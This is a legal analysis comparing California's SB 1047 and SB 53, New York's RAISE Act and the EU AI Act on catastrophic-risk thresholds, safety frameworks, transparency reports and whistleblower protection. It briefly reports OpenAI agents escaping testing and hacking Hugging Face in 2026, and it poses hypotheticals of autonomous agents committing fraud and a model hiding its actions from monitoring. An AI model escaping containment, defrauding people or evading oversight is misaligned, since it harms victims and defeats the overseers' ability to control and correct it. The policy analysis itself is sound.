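SB 1047 covers this case under its clause on autonomous crime. The agents acted with limited human oversight, taking money by deception is a crime that requires intent, and the total is well above $500 million. The clause doesn't require the losses to come from one event. The RAISE Act as passed covers the case in the same way, because the total also exceeds $1 billion and no human inflicted the harm.

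SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both name "theft by false pretense", but they probably don't cover the case, because the damage must arise from "a single incident". Neither law defines "incident". The state could argue that one defective model running one continuous scheme is one incident. The developer would reply that there were 400,000 incidents, none causing more than a few thousand dollars in damage. The developer's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning, especially if the agents worked for different customers and had no contact with each other.

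If human fraudsters had run the scams and used the model only to write better letters, none of the four texts' clauses on autonomous crime would apply. Only SB 1047's open-ended clause could still apply, but it is hard to classify theft from bank accounts as a harm to public safety and security.

In the second case, hackers follow a model's precise instructions to disable part of California's power grid. The attack causes $700 million in damage, and nobody is seriously hurt. SB 1047 covers this attack because its threshold is $500 million and its cyberattack clause includes attacks that follow a model's precise instructions as well as attacks by the model itself. The other three texts don't cover it because the damage is less than $1 billion.

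Raising the damage to $1.5 billion would not change the result, because the later laws count a cyberattack only if the model engages in it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The RAISE Act as passed had a similar condition. SB 53 counts assistance to human attackers only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model's ability to turn ordinary criminals into expert hackers would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk on its own. This seems to me a larger gap than the difference between the $500 million and $1 billion thresholds.

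Inflation would have narrowed the gap between the dollar thresholds. SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold each year with consumer prices, while the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is fixed. After twelve years of 3% inflation, SB 1047's threshold would have reached about $713 million. SB 53's would still be $1 billion, worth about $700 million in today's dollars.

### Systemic risk in the EU

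The EU AI Act's term is "systemic risk", which it defines without a casualty or dollar threshold. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that build on a model. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The marked-up text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

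The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four systemic risks in Appendix 1.4:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Manipulation is the only risk with no counterpart in the state lists. Signatories must also look for other risks, using examples that include public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. The European Commission's *Recital 110* adds the risk of a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

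A European version of the grid attack would fit the Code's cyber category, which expressly includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. It would fit even though human hackers were in charge and the damage stopped at $700 million. The invoice fraud fits less clearly. It could count as harmful manipulation or as a threat to economic security, but the provider could argue that much weaker models can send false invoices too.

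That argument is possible because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), in its discussion of Article 51, reads the definition as requiring both such capabilities and a genuine systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter took a similar view in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The EU covers many more subjects than the states do, but a harm that older models cause just as easily may therefore fall outside its definition.

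### Slow and diffuse harms

Critics object that the state definitions miss harm that builds up gradually or spreads thinly over many people. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, contrasts the high American thresholds with the EU's attention to rights violations and environmental harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls California's definition relatively broad, but notes that it covers only specific kinds of risk above a high threshold. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses nearly the same definition, and Luskin finds the single-incident standard "too high" for employees who want to report a danger. An engineer who sees a problem early may not know whether it could injure 20 people or 200.

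Wiener's defence is that SB 53 was never meant to cover every risk from AI. In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, he said that other bills deal with discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams. A California Assembly analysis similarly distinguishes frontier models from the simpler automated systems that help decide who gets a job or medical care. Those systems can discriminate because of past bias in their data.

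A narrow definition also makes the duties easier to carry out. A developer can test before release whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, and can set a threshold for acting on the result. There is no comparable test for job losses, which depend on what thousands of employers later do with the model. If the definition included every social effect of AI, safety plans would probably become longer and vaguer, and it would be harder to show that a company had broken its plan.

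This defence works well for discrimination and job losses, but not for the single-incident rule. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk of autonomous theft, so adding up the losses from connected thefts would not require them to study anything new. SB 1047 has wording for this in its cyberattack clause, which covers "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

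## From a duty of care to a duty to follow one's own plan

Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, a court could have found that a developer had not been careful enough. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a court mostly compares what a large frontier developer did with its published plan.

### SB 1047's rules, from training to release

The bill's first duties applied before training began. Section 22603(a) of the enrolled text from the California Legislature required the developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as a foreign intelligence service. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down and have a written safety and security protocol.

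The bill required that protocol to include protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would test the model, and how the tests accounted for later modifications and the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one. Senior staff had to make sure that employees and contractors followed the protocol as written. Section 22603(a)(8) also required developers to use reasonable care to take "other appropriate measures", so a developer couldn't excuse a missing safeguard by saying its protocol didn't mention it.

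Before releasing the model, or using it in its own business, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm (section 22603(b)). It had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and to ensure as far as possible that investigators could trace the model's actions back to the model.

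Section 22603(c) banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, "reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance. A company could not have withheld a dangerous model from the public but used it to write its own software.

The ban in section 22603(c) went further than the duties of care. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model whose remaining risk was too high, even if the developer had taken all the care those duties required.

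### How a court would have judged reasonable care

SB 1047 doesn't define an unreasonable risk. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a better filter costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. It lowers the expected loss by 0.004 × $2 billion, or $8 million, so a careful developer would pay for it.

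The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence for a new AI model. Section 22606(b) gives courts four more practical things to look at:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- how the protocol, on paper and in practice, compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models
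- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks

The bill calls these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A developer that had followed its protocol could rely on the second consideration, but a court could still decide that the protocol was poor.

The comparison with other developers could have raised or lowered standards. If one laboratory started testing its models with outside virologists, its rivals would have looked worse in court until they did something similar. But a developer that cut its testing would have looked no worse than the rest if the whole industry had done the same. The words "not conclusive" limit that danger. In 1932, Hand held that the owners of two tugs whose barges sank in a storm were at fault for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either. A Californian court could have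 treated AI developers the same way. The comparison would have been least useful for the developer with the most powerful model, because it has no close peers.

### The RAISE Act as passed

The New York State Senate's June 2025 text of the RAISE Act is similar to SB 1047 at its core but requires fewer steps, and its duties start before deployment instead of before training. Under § 1421(1), a large developer must implement a safety and security protocol, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Section 1421(2) bans any deployment that would create such a risk. This ban would also have covered a company's own use of a model, because the text defines "deploy" to include internal use, with exceptions like those in SB 1047.

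The New York text lists no factors for judging any of this. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the text gives the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. That is overstated, since the attorney general could only sue, and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. But a company facing a vague standard and a fine in the millions might have settled before any judge ruled, and the attorney general's view would then have prevailed in practice.

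### The ten subjects of a framework

SB 53 has neither a general duty of care nor a ban on release. A California Assembly analysis calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that after the technology industry lobbied legislators, they weakened the bill by trading away safety and liability provisions.

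Under section 22757.12(a), a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework on ten subjects. New York copied the list into § 1421(1) of the amended RAISE Act. Most of the subjects correspond to something that SB 1047 regulated directly:

| The framework describes how the developer deals with | Nearest rule in SB 1047 (§ 22603) |
|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Must consider best practices and official guidance (i) |
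| 2. Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Testing procedure must take reasonable care to detect unreasonable risk (a)(3) |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards (b)(3) |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | No release or internal use at unreasonable risk (c) |
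| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Annual independent audit (e) |
| 6. Updating the framework | Annual review of the protocol (a)(6) |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Reasonable cybersecurity protections (a)(1) |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Protocol must describe when the developer would shut a model down (a)(3) |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure all this happens | Senior staff responsible for compliance (a)(4) |
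| 10. Managing risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | Safeguards and ban apply to internal use (b), (c) |

The law sets the subjects a company's plan must cover, but the company decides what to write about each. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 doesn't specify standards or methods, and Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test. On the fifth subject, a company could arguably write that it doesn't use third parties, since that also describes its approach.

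The company's freedom has some limits. The text in GovBuddy defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (section 22757.11(g)), and a page stating that the company trusts its engineers' judgement would hardly qualify. The attorney general can also sue a company that fails to publish "a compliant document", and could argue that a framework with one empty sentence on cybersecurity doesn't comply. California has yet to settle how much detail it will expect, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists this among the main choices the state faces in implementing the law. Much also depends on how strictly the attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces the requirement. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him saying his team is "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

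New York's wording gives its attorney general a better argument. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the final text from the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect, though "handles" may modestly suggest that the state expects an account of actual operations. The words "in detail" probably matter more. A sentence such as "we evaluate dangerous capabilities using appropriate methods" describes an approach but gives no detail. New York's office could also use its rule-making power to specify how much detail is enough. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power over frameworks.

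### The rule against false statements

Both later laws add the same honesty rule and exception, SB 53 in section 22757.12(e) and the amended RAISE Act in section 1421(4). A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still be a violation.

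The earlier texts had weaker rules against false or misleading statements. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the state would have had to prove that a large developer misled people "knowingly", although the rule also covered omissions (§ 1421(5)). Section 22607(a)(3) of SB 1047 covered false statements about the protocol only if they violated another provision of state law.

### An invented case: a release after thin testing

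An AI company with $5 billion in annual revenue publishes its plan for testing its models for biological weapons risk. Each new model answers 300 multiple-choice questions. If a model gets less than 60% right, the company does no further tests and releases it with a basic filter. Its newest model, trained with 4×10^26 operations, gets 52%, and the company releases it. Rivals with similar models spend weeks on trials with biologists and also test versions with the safeguards removed. A month later, academics show that the new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, though nobody has misused it yet.

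Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, or that the release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's best defence is that it followed its protocol. The other three factors favour the state, because the protocol was thin, competitors did much more, and 300 questions are a poor investigation of a risk of mass casualties. The state could also attack the protocol itself, since section 22603(a)(3) requires a testing procedure that takes reasonable care and covers later modifications. Both sides would need experts on how much the model adds to what a novice could find elsewhere. The state could seek an injunction without showing that anyone had been harmed, but a fine would require actual harm or an imminent threat.

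The ban in the RAISE Act as passed would be harder to use, because a human would carry out any attack. The attorney general would have to show an unreasonable risk of an attack that was a reasonably foreseeable, probable consequence of the release. A claim about the protocol looks easier, because the state would not have to prove how likely an attack was. Section 1420(12)(c) requires a detailed procedure for testing whether someone could misuse or modify the model in a way that increases the risk of critical harm. The quiz measures what the model knows and never tests a modified version, so the state could argue that the company had no valid protocol.

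Under SB 53, the company followed its framework, so the attorney general would have to find fault with a document. The framework has a threshold, a test and a filter, which is probably enough to comply on those subjects. The attorney general would therefore probably have to challenge the company's statements about the model. If its release report gives the 52% score and the 60% threshold and claims nothing more, the statement is true and the state probably loses. If the report says the model poses no serious biological risk, the state can argue that this is materially misleading. The company would reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, and the court would have to decide whether anyone could reasonably draw that conclusion from 300 questions. The court would then be judging the quality of the testing, much as it would have under SB 1047, but only because the company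 had made a confident claim.

The amended RAISE Act leads to nearly the same result. The attorney general could also argue that the framework lacks detail, but this framework specifies the number of questions and the pass mark. In New York, a vague promise of "rigorous testing" would be easier to attack than this precise but weak framework.

The result changes if the company promised in its framework to run a month of trials with biologists and skipped them to meet a launch date. Under both later laws, the attorney general would need only the published framework and proof that the trials didn't take place, with no testimony about how dangerous the model is. SB 1047 would have allowed a similar claim, because section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to ensure that its protocol "is implemented as written". The later laws kept that rule and dropped the requirement that the plan be good enough.

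### Weak plans and loosened plans

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It rates the law "vague" on safety, one step above the lowest grade, partly because the law never prohibits a release. It notes that SB 1047's ban would have scored higher. The rating depends on the analysis's own principles, which require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. "Intentions" also understates what SB 53 requires, because a company can break the law by departing from its published framework. But the objection is right about the laboratory with the quiz, which could comply with SB 53 by promising little and describing it accurately.

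A company can also start with a strong framework and loosen it later. Section 22757.12(b)(2) of SB 53 requires the company to publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently justify dropping a test by saying that its competitors release models without it. New York's rule is the same.

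The 30-day period also creates a timing problem. A company could drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The state could argue that the old framework binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the 30 days seem to start only once the change has been made. The company would at least have trouble hiding the dropped test, because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model.

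SB 1047 gave developers the same 30 days as SB 53 to publish a changed protocol, and it didn't require them to justify the change (section 22603(a)(7)(D)). Loosening a protocol was less attractive under SB 1047 because the new version still had to meet the standard of reasonable care. SB 53's weakness is more the lack of such a standard than its rules on amendments.

Supporters of the later laws reply that nobody yet knows enough to set the standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from experts after the veto, based its principles on "trust but verify". Ziosi explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so under this approach they design their own risk management and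 disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims.

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is weaker against SB 1047, which didn't prescribe particular tests. A duty of reasonable care changes as good practice changes, without new legislation. The better argument against the duty is that companies would have learned what it required only from lawsuits, possibly years after they made the relevant decisions.

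Publication also lets outsiders compare the plans. A journalist could set the 300-question quiz beside a rival's month of trials and embarrass the laboratory into doing more. Comparison is harder than it could be because companies may redact some of the content and the laws set no common thresholds or format, so one company's "high" risk may be another's "medium". Having a worse protocol than its peers would have counted against a developer in court under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it mainly damages the developer's reputation.

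In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, the narrower law, did not cover the hack, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

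The state might not have had an easy case under SB 1047 either. The bill exempted testing from its ban only if it was "reasonable evaluation", and the attorney general could have argued that a test from which models can escape is not reasonable. Developers would also have had a duty, starting before training, to take other appropriate measures against critical harm. But the state would still have had to connect the escape to an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been hard for a hack of one company. Under SB 53, a claim that a company contained its models badly has to start from what the company promised about internal use in its framework.

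### What ordinary negligence law adds

Both later laws leave duties under other law intact (section 5(c) of SB 53 and § 1424 of the amended RAISE Act), as did both earlier texts. The most important of these is the ordinary duty not to injure people through carelessness. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused them harm. A developer that follows a weak framework can therefore comply with SB 53 and still lose a negligence case.

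Singer and Phillips-Robins recall that critics attacked SB 1047 for creating new liability for harms from AI. Part of that liability already existed, since victims could sue a careless developer without the bill. The bill would have made a larger change by letting the state go to court before anyone was hurt.

Negligence law is a poor substitute for that power. In the quiz example, nobody has been harmed yet, so nobody can sue for damages. After an attack, the victims would have to prove that the model made a difference, and the developer would blame the attacker, whose deliberate crime can relieve others of responsibility. Courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which would exclude many businesses that lose sales in a long power cut. The damage from a pandemic would far exceed what any developer could pay, so the threat of lawsuits gives a company too little reason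 to prevent one.

Published frameworks should, however, make negligence easier to prove. Victims can use other companies' frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer does, which is the comparison in SB 1047's third factor. They can also use a company's own framework against it. Under Section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a defendant is presumed negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. A company that breaks its framework violates SB 53, so a victim could try to invoke the presumption. It is uncertain whether courts will apply it to a transparency law, but the possibility gives a company's lawyers another reason to keep the commitments in its framework modest.

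### The European duty to mitigate

Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever they have promised in their own plans. Article 55(1)(a) also requires them to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The laboratory with the 300-question quiz would struggle to meet the state-of-the-art standard while its rivals ran trials with biologists.

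The Code of Practice resembles SB 53 more closely, because a signatory writes its own safety and security framework and defines its own levels of risk. But the signatory must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and it may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Its safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

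The Code also leaves the company considerable discretion, because the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. But if the European Commission finds that the company's framework leaves a serious systemic risk in place, it can require the company to reduce that risk, even if the company has followed its framework exactly.

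## What the public sees and what only government sees

To check whether a company has followed its safety plan, an outsider needs to read the plan and, ideally, the records behind it. All four state texts require developers to publish a version of the plan with sensitive passages removed. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, officials could also have demanded the fuller version. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act drop that right but add a requirement that companies regularly send officials confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

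| Document | Required by | What the public gets | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | SB 1047, RAISE Act as passed | Redacted copy | Redacted copy, and the fuller text on request |
| Audit report | SB 1047 | Redacted copy | Redacted copy, and the full text on request |
| Signed compliance statement | SB 1047 | No publication required | Full statement |
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53, RAISE Act as amended | Published copy, possibly redacted | The published copy |
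| Transparency report | SB 53, RAISE Act as amended | Published copy, possibly redacted | The published copy |
| Summary of risk from internal use | SB 53, RAISE Act as amended | Nothing | The summary |

### SB 1047: the attorney general's file

Section 22603(a)(7) of SB 1047, as enrolled, would have required a developer to publish a redacted copy of its protocol and send the same copy to the attorney general, who could request the unredacted one. The yearly audit report would also have had a redacted public version and an unredacted version available to the attorney general on request. The attorney general's copies would have been exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request a state agency's files.

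The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the compliance statement every year, and the first one was due within 30 days of the model's release or its first working use inside the company. The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them. The signer also had to describe how they had verified compliance and which materials they had reviewed, so an executive who had not looked at the test results would have had to disclose that or make a false statement. The later laws do not require such a signature.

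The bill didn't require developers to publish the statement, but section 22603 exempted only the protocol and the audit report from the Public Records Act. A journalist could therefore have requested the statement from the attorney general, who would have needed another ground for refusing, such as the general protection for trade secrets.

Much of the best evidence would have stayed inside the company. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but only the outside auditor would have had an express right to see the unredacted materials behind the protocol.

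### Transparency reports

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a new kind of document, the transparency report, before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (section 22757.12(c) of SB 53 and § 1421(3) of the amended RAISE Act).

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven items: its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these directly concerns catastrophic risk.

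Large frontier developers must add summaries of the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Because the laws require only summaries, a reader might learn that a model stayed below a danger threshold without learning what the test was. A company can put all of this in its system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with new models. The text of SB 53 on GovBuddy also encourages reports that match or exceed the industry's best practices, but New York left that sentence out.

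A company has some control over when a transparency report is due. Its framework must describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to require a new report, so in practice each company writes its own definition of "substantially modified". A company that improves its model's coding ability every month could decide that only a new version number counts. Both laws also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company never has to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use.

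### Redactions

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonably necessary" | Necessary | Necessary |
| Permitted grounds | Public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information | The same, plus employee and customer privacy and legally controlled information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws |
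| Duty to explain redactions | No | No | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| How long the developer keeps the original | While the model is available, plus five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| State's right to the original | On request | On request, except what federal law requires the developer to withhold | None stated |

A blacked-out page might hide instructions that would help an attacker, or an embarrassing test result. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the company to describe what kind of material it removed and why, so an outsider can at least tell that the page concerned, for example, biological test questions.

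The later laws give officials no routine way to check the explanation, including whether a company has wrongly labeled a bad result a trade secret. The attorney general could still get the original through an investigation or a lawsuit, but would need a reason to start one, and the missing passage may be the only evidence. The shorter retention period adds to the problem. If a developer offered a model for four years, SB 1047 would have required it to keep the original protocol for nine. SB 53 requires developers to keep the original for five years and doesn't specify when that period begins.

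The statute gives officials no tool for doing the checks Ziosi describes on redacted passages, which is an awkward gap in a law based on "trust but verify".

New York could close the gap without new legislation. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the Act. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's text lets DIGIT consider further reporting rules, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Such a rule could arguably require unredacted frameworks. DIGIT would then have to rely on the general exemptions in New York's public-records law to keep them secret, because the Act's own exemption doesn't mention frameworks.

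### Summaries of risk from internal use

Companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against high-risk cyber activity to test what the agents could do.

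Both later laws require a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The summary goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and to DIGIT in New York.

A developer in California can change the reporting schedule by specifying another "reasonable schedule" in writing, while a developer in New York has to request the change and needs DIGIT's agreement. A company that prefers to report once a year in California can inform Cal OES, which would then have to argue that a year is unreasonable. In New York the company has to keep reporting quarterly until DIGIT accepts the change.

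The word "any" also limits the duty, because the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and this provision doesn't require it to make any. Its framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, but if the framework provides for only one brief review a year, the state will get only a summary of that review.

Suppose a company trains a model in January, lets its engineers use it to write software from 1 February, and releases it in September. Under SB 1047, the public could have read the redacted protocol before training began, and the attorney general would have had a signed statement by early March. Under SB 53, Cal OES might receive a summary in the spring, but the public gets no report on the model until its release in September, and none if the company never releases it.

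### Public-records exemptions and sharing

Both later laws exempt internal-use summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. SB 53 also exempts reports from employees. The reason given in Section 6 is that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

New York's exemption contains what looks like a drafting error. Section 1422(6) protects reports on internal use made under § 1421, but the duty to make those reports is in § 1422(2). California's cross-reference is correct, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the exemption. A court would probably protect the reports anyway, because § 1422(2) requires DIGIT to create a way to submit them confidentially.

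California restricts sharing between agencies more than New York does. Section 22757.13(e) of SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The section does not cover internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to personnel with "a specific need to know".

This could keep a summary from the attorney general, the only official who can sue if it is misleading. SB 53's ban on materially false statements covers non-public statements too, so it applies to a misleading summary. The attorney general's staff could argue that they have a specific need to know, but the office's omission from the sharing list counts against that argument.

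New York's § 1422(5) avoids this problem. DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. When it sends them, it "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" those risks.

Narayan proposes that New York use this freedom to share its reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The proposal looks legally sound, because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator and § 1422(5) doesn't limit "governmental entities" to those of New York. A state with no frontier AI law could then learn of a danger at a company whose products its residents use. New York could even give California's attorney general the kind of summary that Cal OES may be unable to hand over.

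The Act exempts shared reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but it can't change the law of another state. If DIGIT sent a report to another state, a journalist could request it there, and whether it was released would depend on that state's exemptions. A secure platform protects the report from hackers but not from a valid records request, so DIGIT would have to choose recipients whose laws let them keep it confidential.

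Some of this information will reach the public in summary form. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and California's attorney general must do the same for employee reports. DIGIT's annual reports begin in 2028 and can include anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could cover trends in internal use. Cal OES's report has no similar open-ended category. All these reports go to the governor and legislators.

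Anonymity will be hard to preserve. If SB 53's full duties apply to only five to eight companies, as Brookings estimates, a description of a single incident could identify the developer. Officials may respond with very general reports.

### Publicity or confidentiality

The findings in section 1 of SB 53 state that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Academics can test a company's claims, and a bank choosing between two models can ask why only one developer used outside evaluators. The legislators also found that companies' existing voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient.

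A public dispute over OpenAI's SB 53 documents in September 2026 gives some support to this argument. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports on an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. None of the three system cards gives a tier for any category.

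OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The Midas Project has a good case on loss of control, which it says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. If OpenAI did assess that risk under its new framework, SB 53 required it to summarize the assessment in its transparency report. If OpenAI did not assess the risk, it appears to have violated the framework. The case on manipulation is narrower because SB 53 does not count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the claim would have to rest on the framework alone.

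A small nonprofit found this gap by comparing published documents, without a subpoena or an inside source. But the documents didn't show whether OpenAI had skipped the assessments or only failed to publish them. The analysis also covers only one company, so it doesn't measure how complete other developers' reports are.

Security is the strongest reason for confidentiality. Publishing precisely how a filter detects dangerous biology questions would help people get past it, and describing how a company guards its model weights would help others steal them. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding results. A competitor could learn from a new testing method, but it would gain much less from learning that the model failed the test.

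Staff also have a reason to write as little as possible in a report that rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers will read, and they may be franker in a confidential summary. That seems a fair reason to keep internal-use summaries private, provided that the officials who receive them can spot what is missing, since no one else outside the company can.

### Employees as a source

AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that employees are much better placed than regulators to detect risks, because AI changes quickly and few outsiders understand it. It adds that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, so they are of little use when dangerous conduct is not yet illegal.

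SB 1047 dealt with that problem directly. Section 22607 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Its definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Officials could have published a complaint, after removing confidential or dangerous details, if they thought this served the public interest.

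SB 53 protects a smaller group of whistleblowers, "covered employees" who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Other employees are still protected by section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code when they report lawbreaking, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of its own rules. But they have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. For example, a software engineer with no safety role might notice that a new model has started hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software. The engineer can report a violation if the company committed in its framework to investigating such behaviour and then ignored it.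 Without that commitment, there may be nothing illegal to report, so a weaker framework also gives these employees less protection.

SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or the problem. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give whoever uses it monthly updates, and report to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any who are accused. An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

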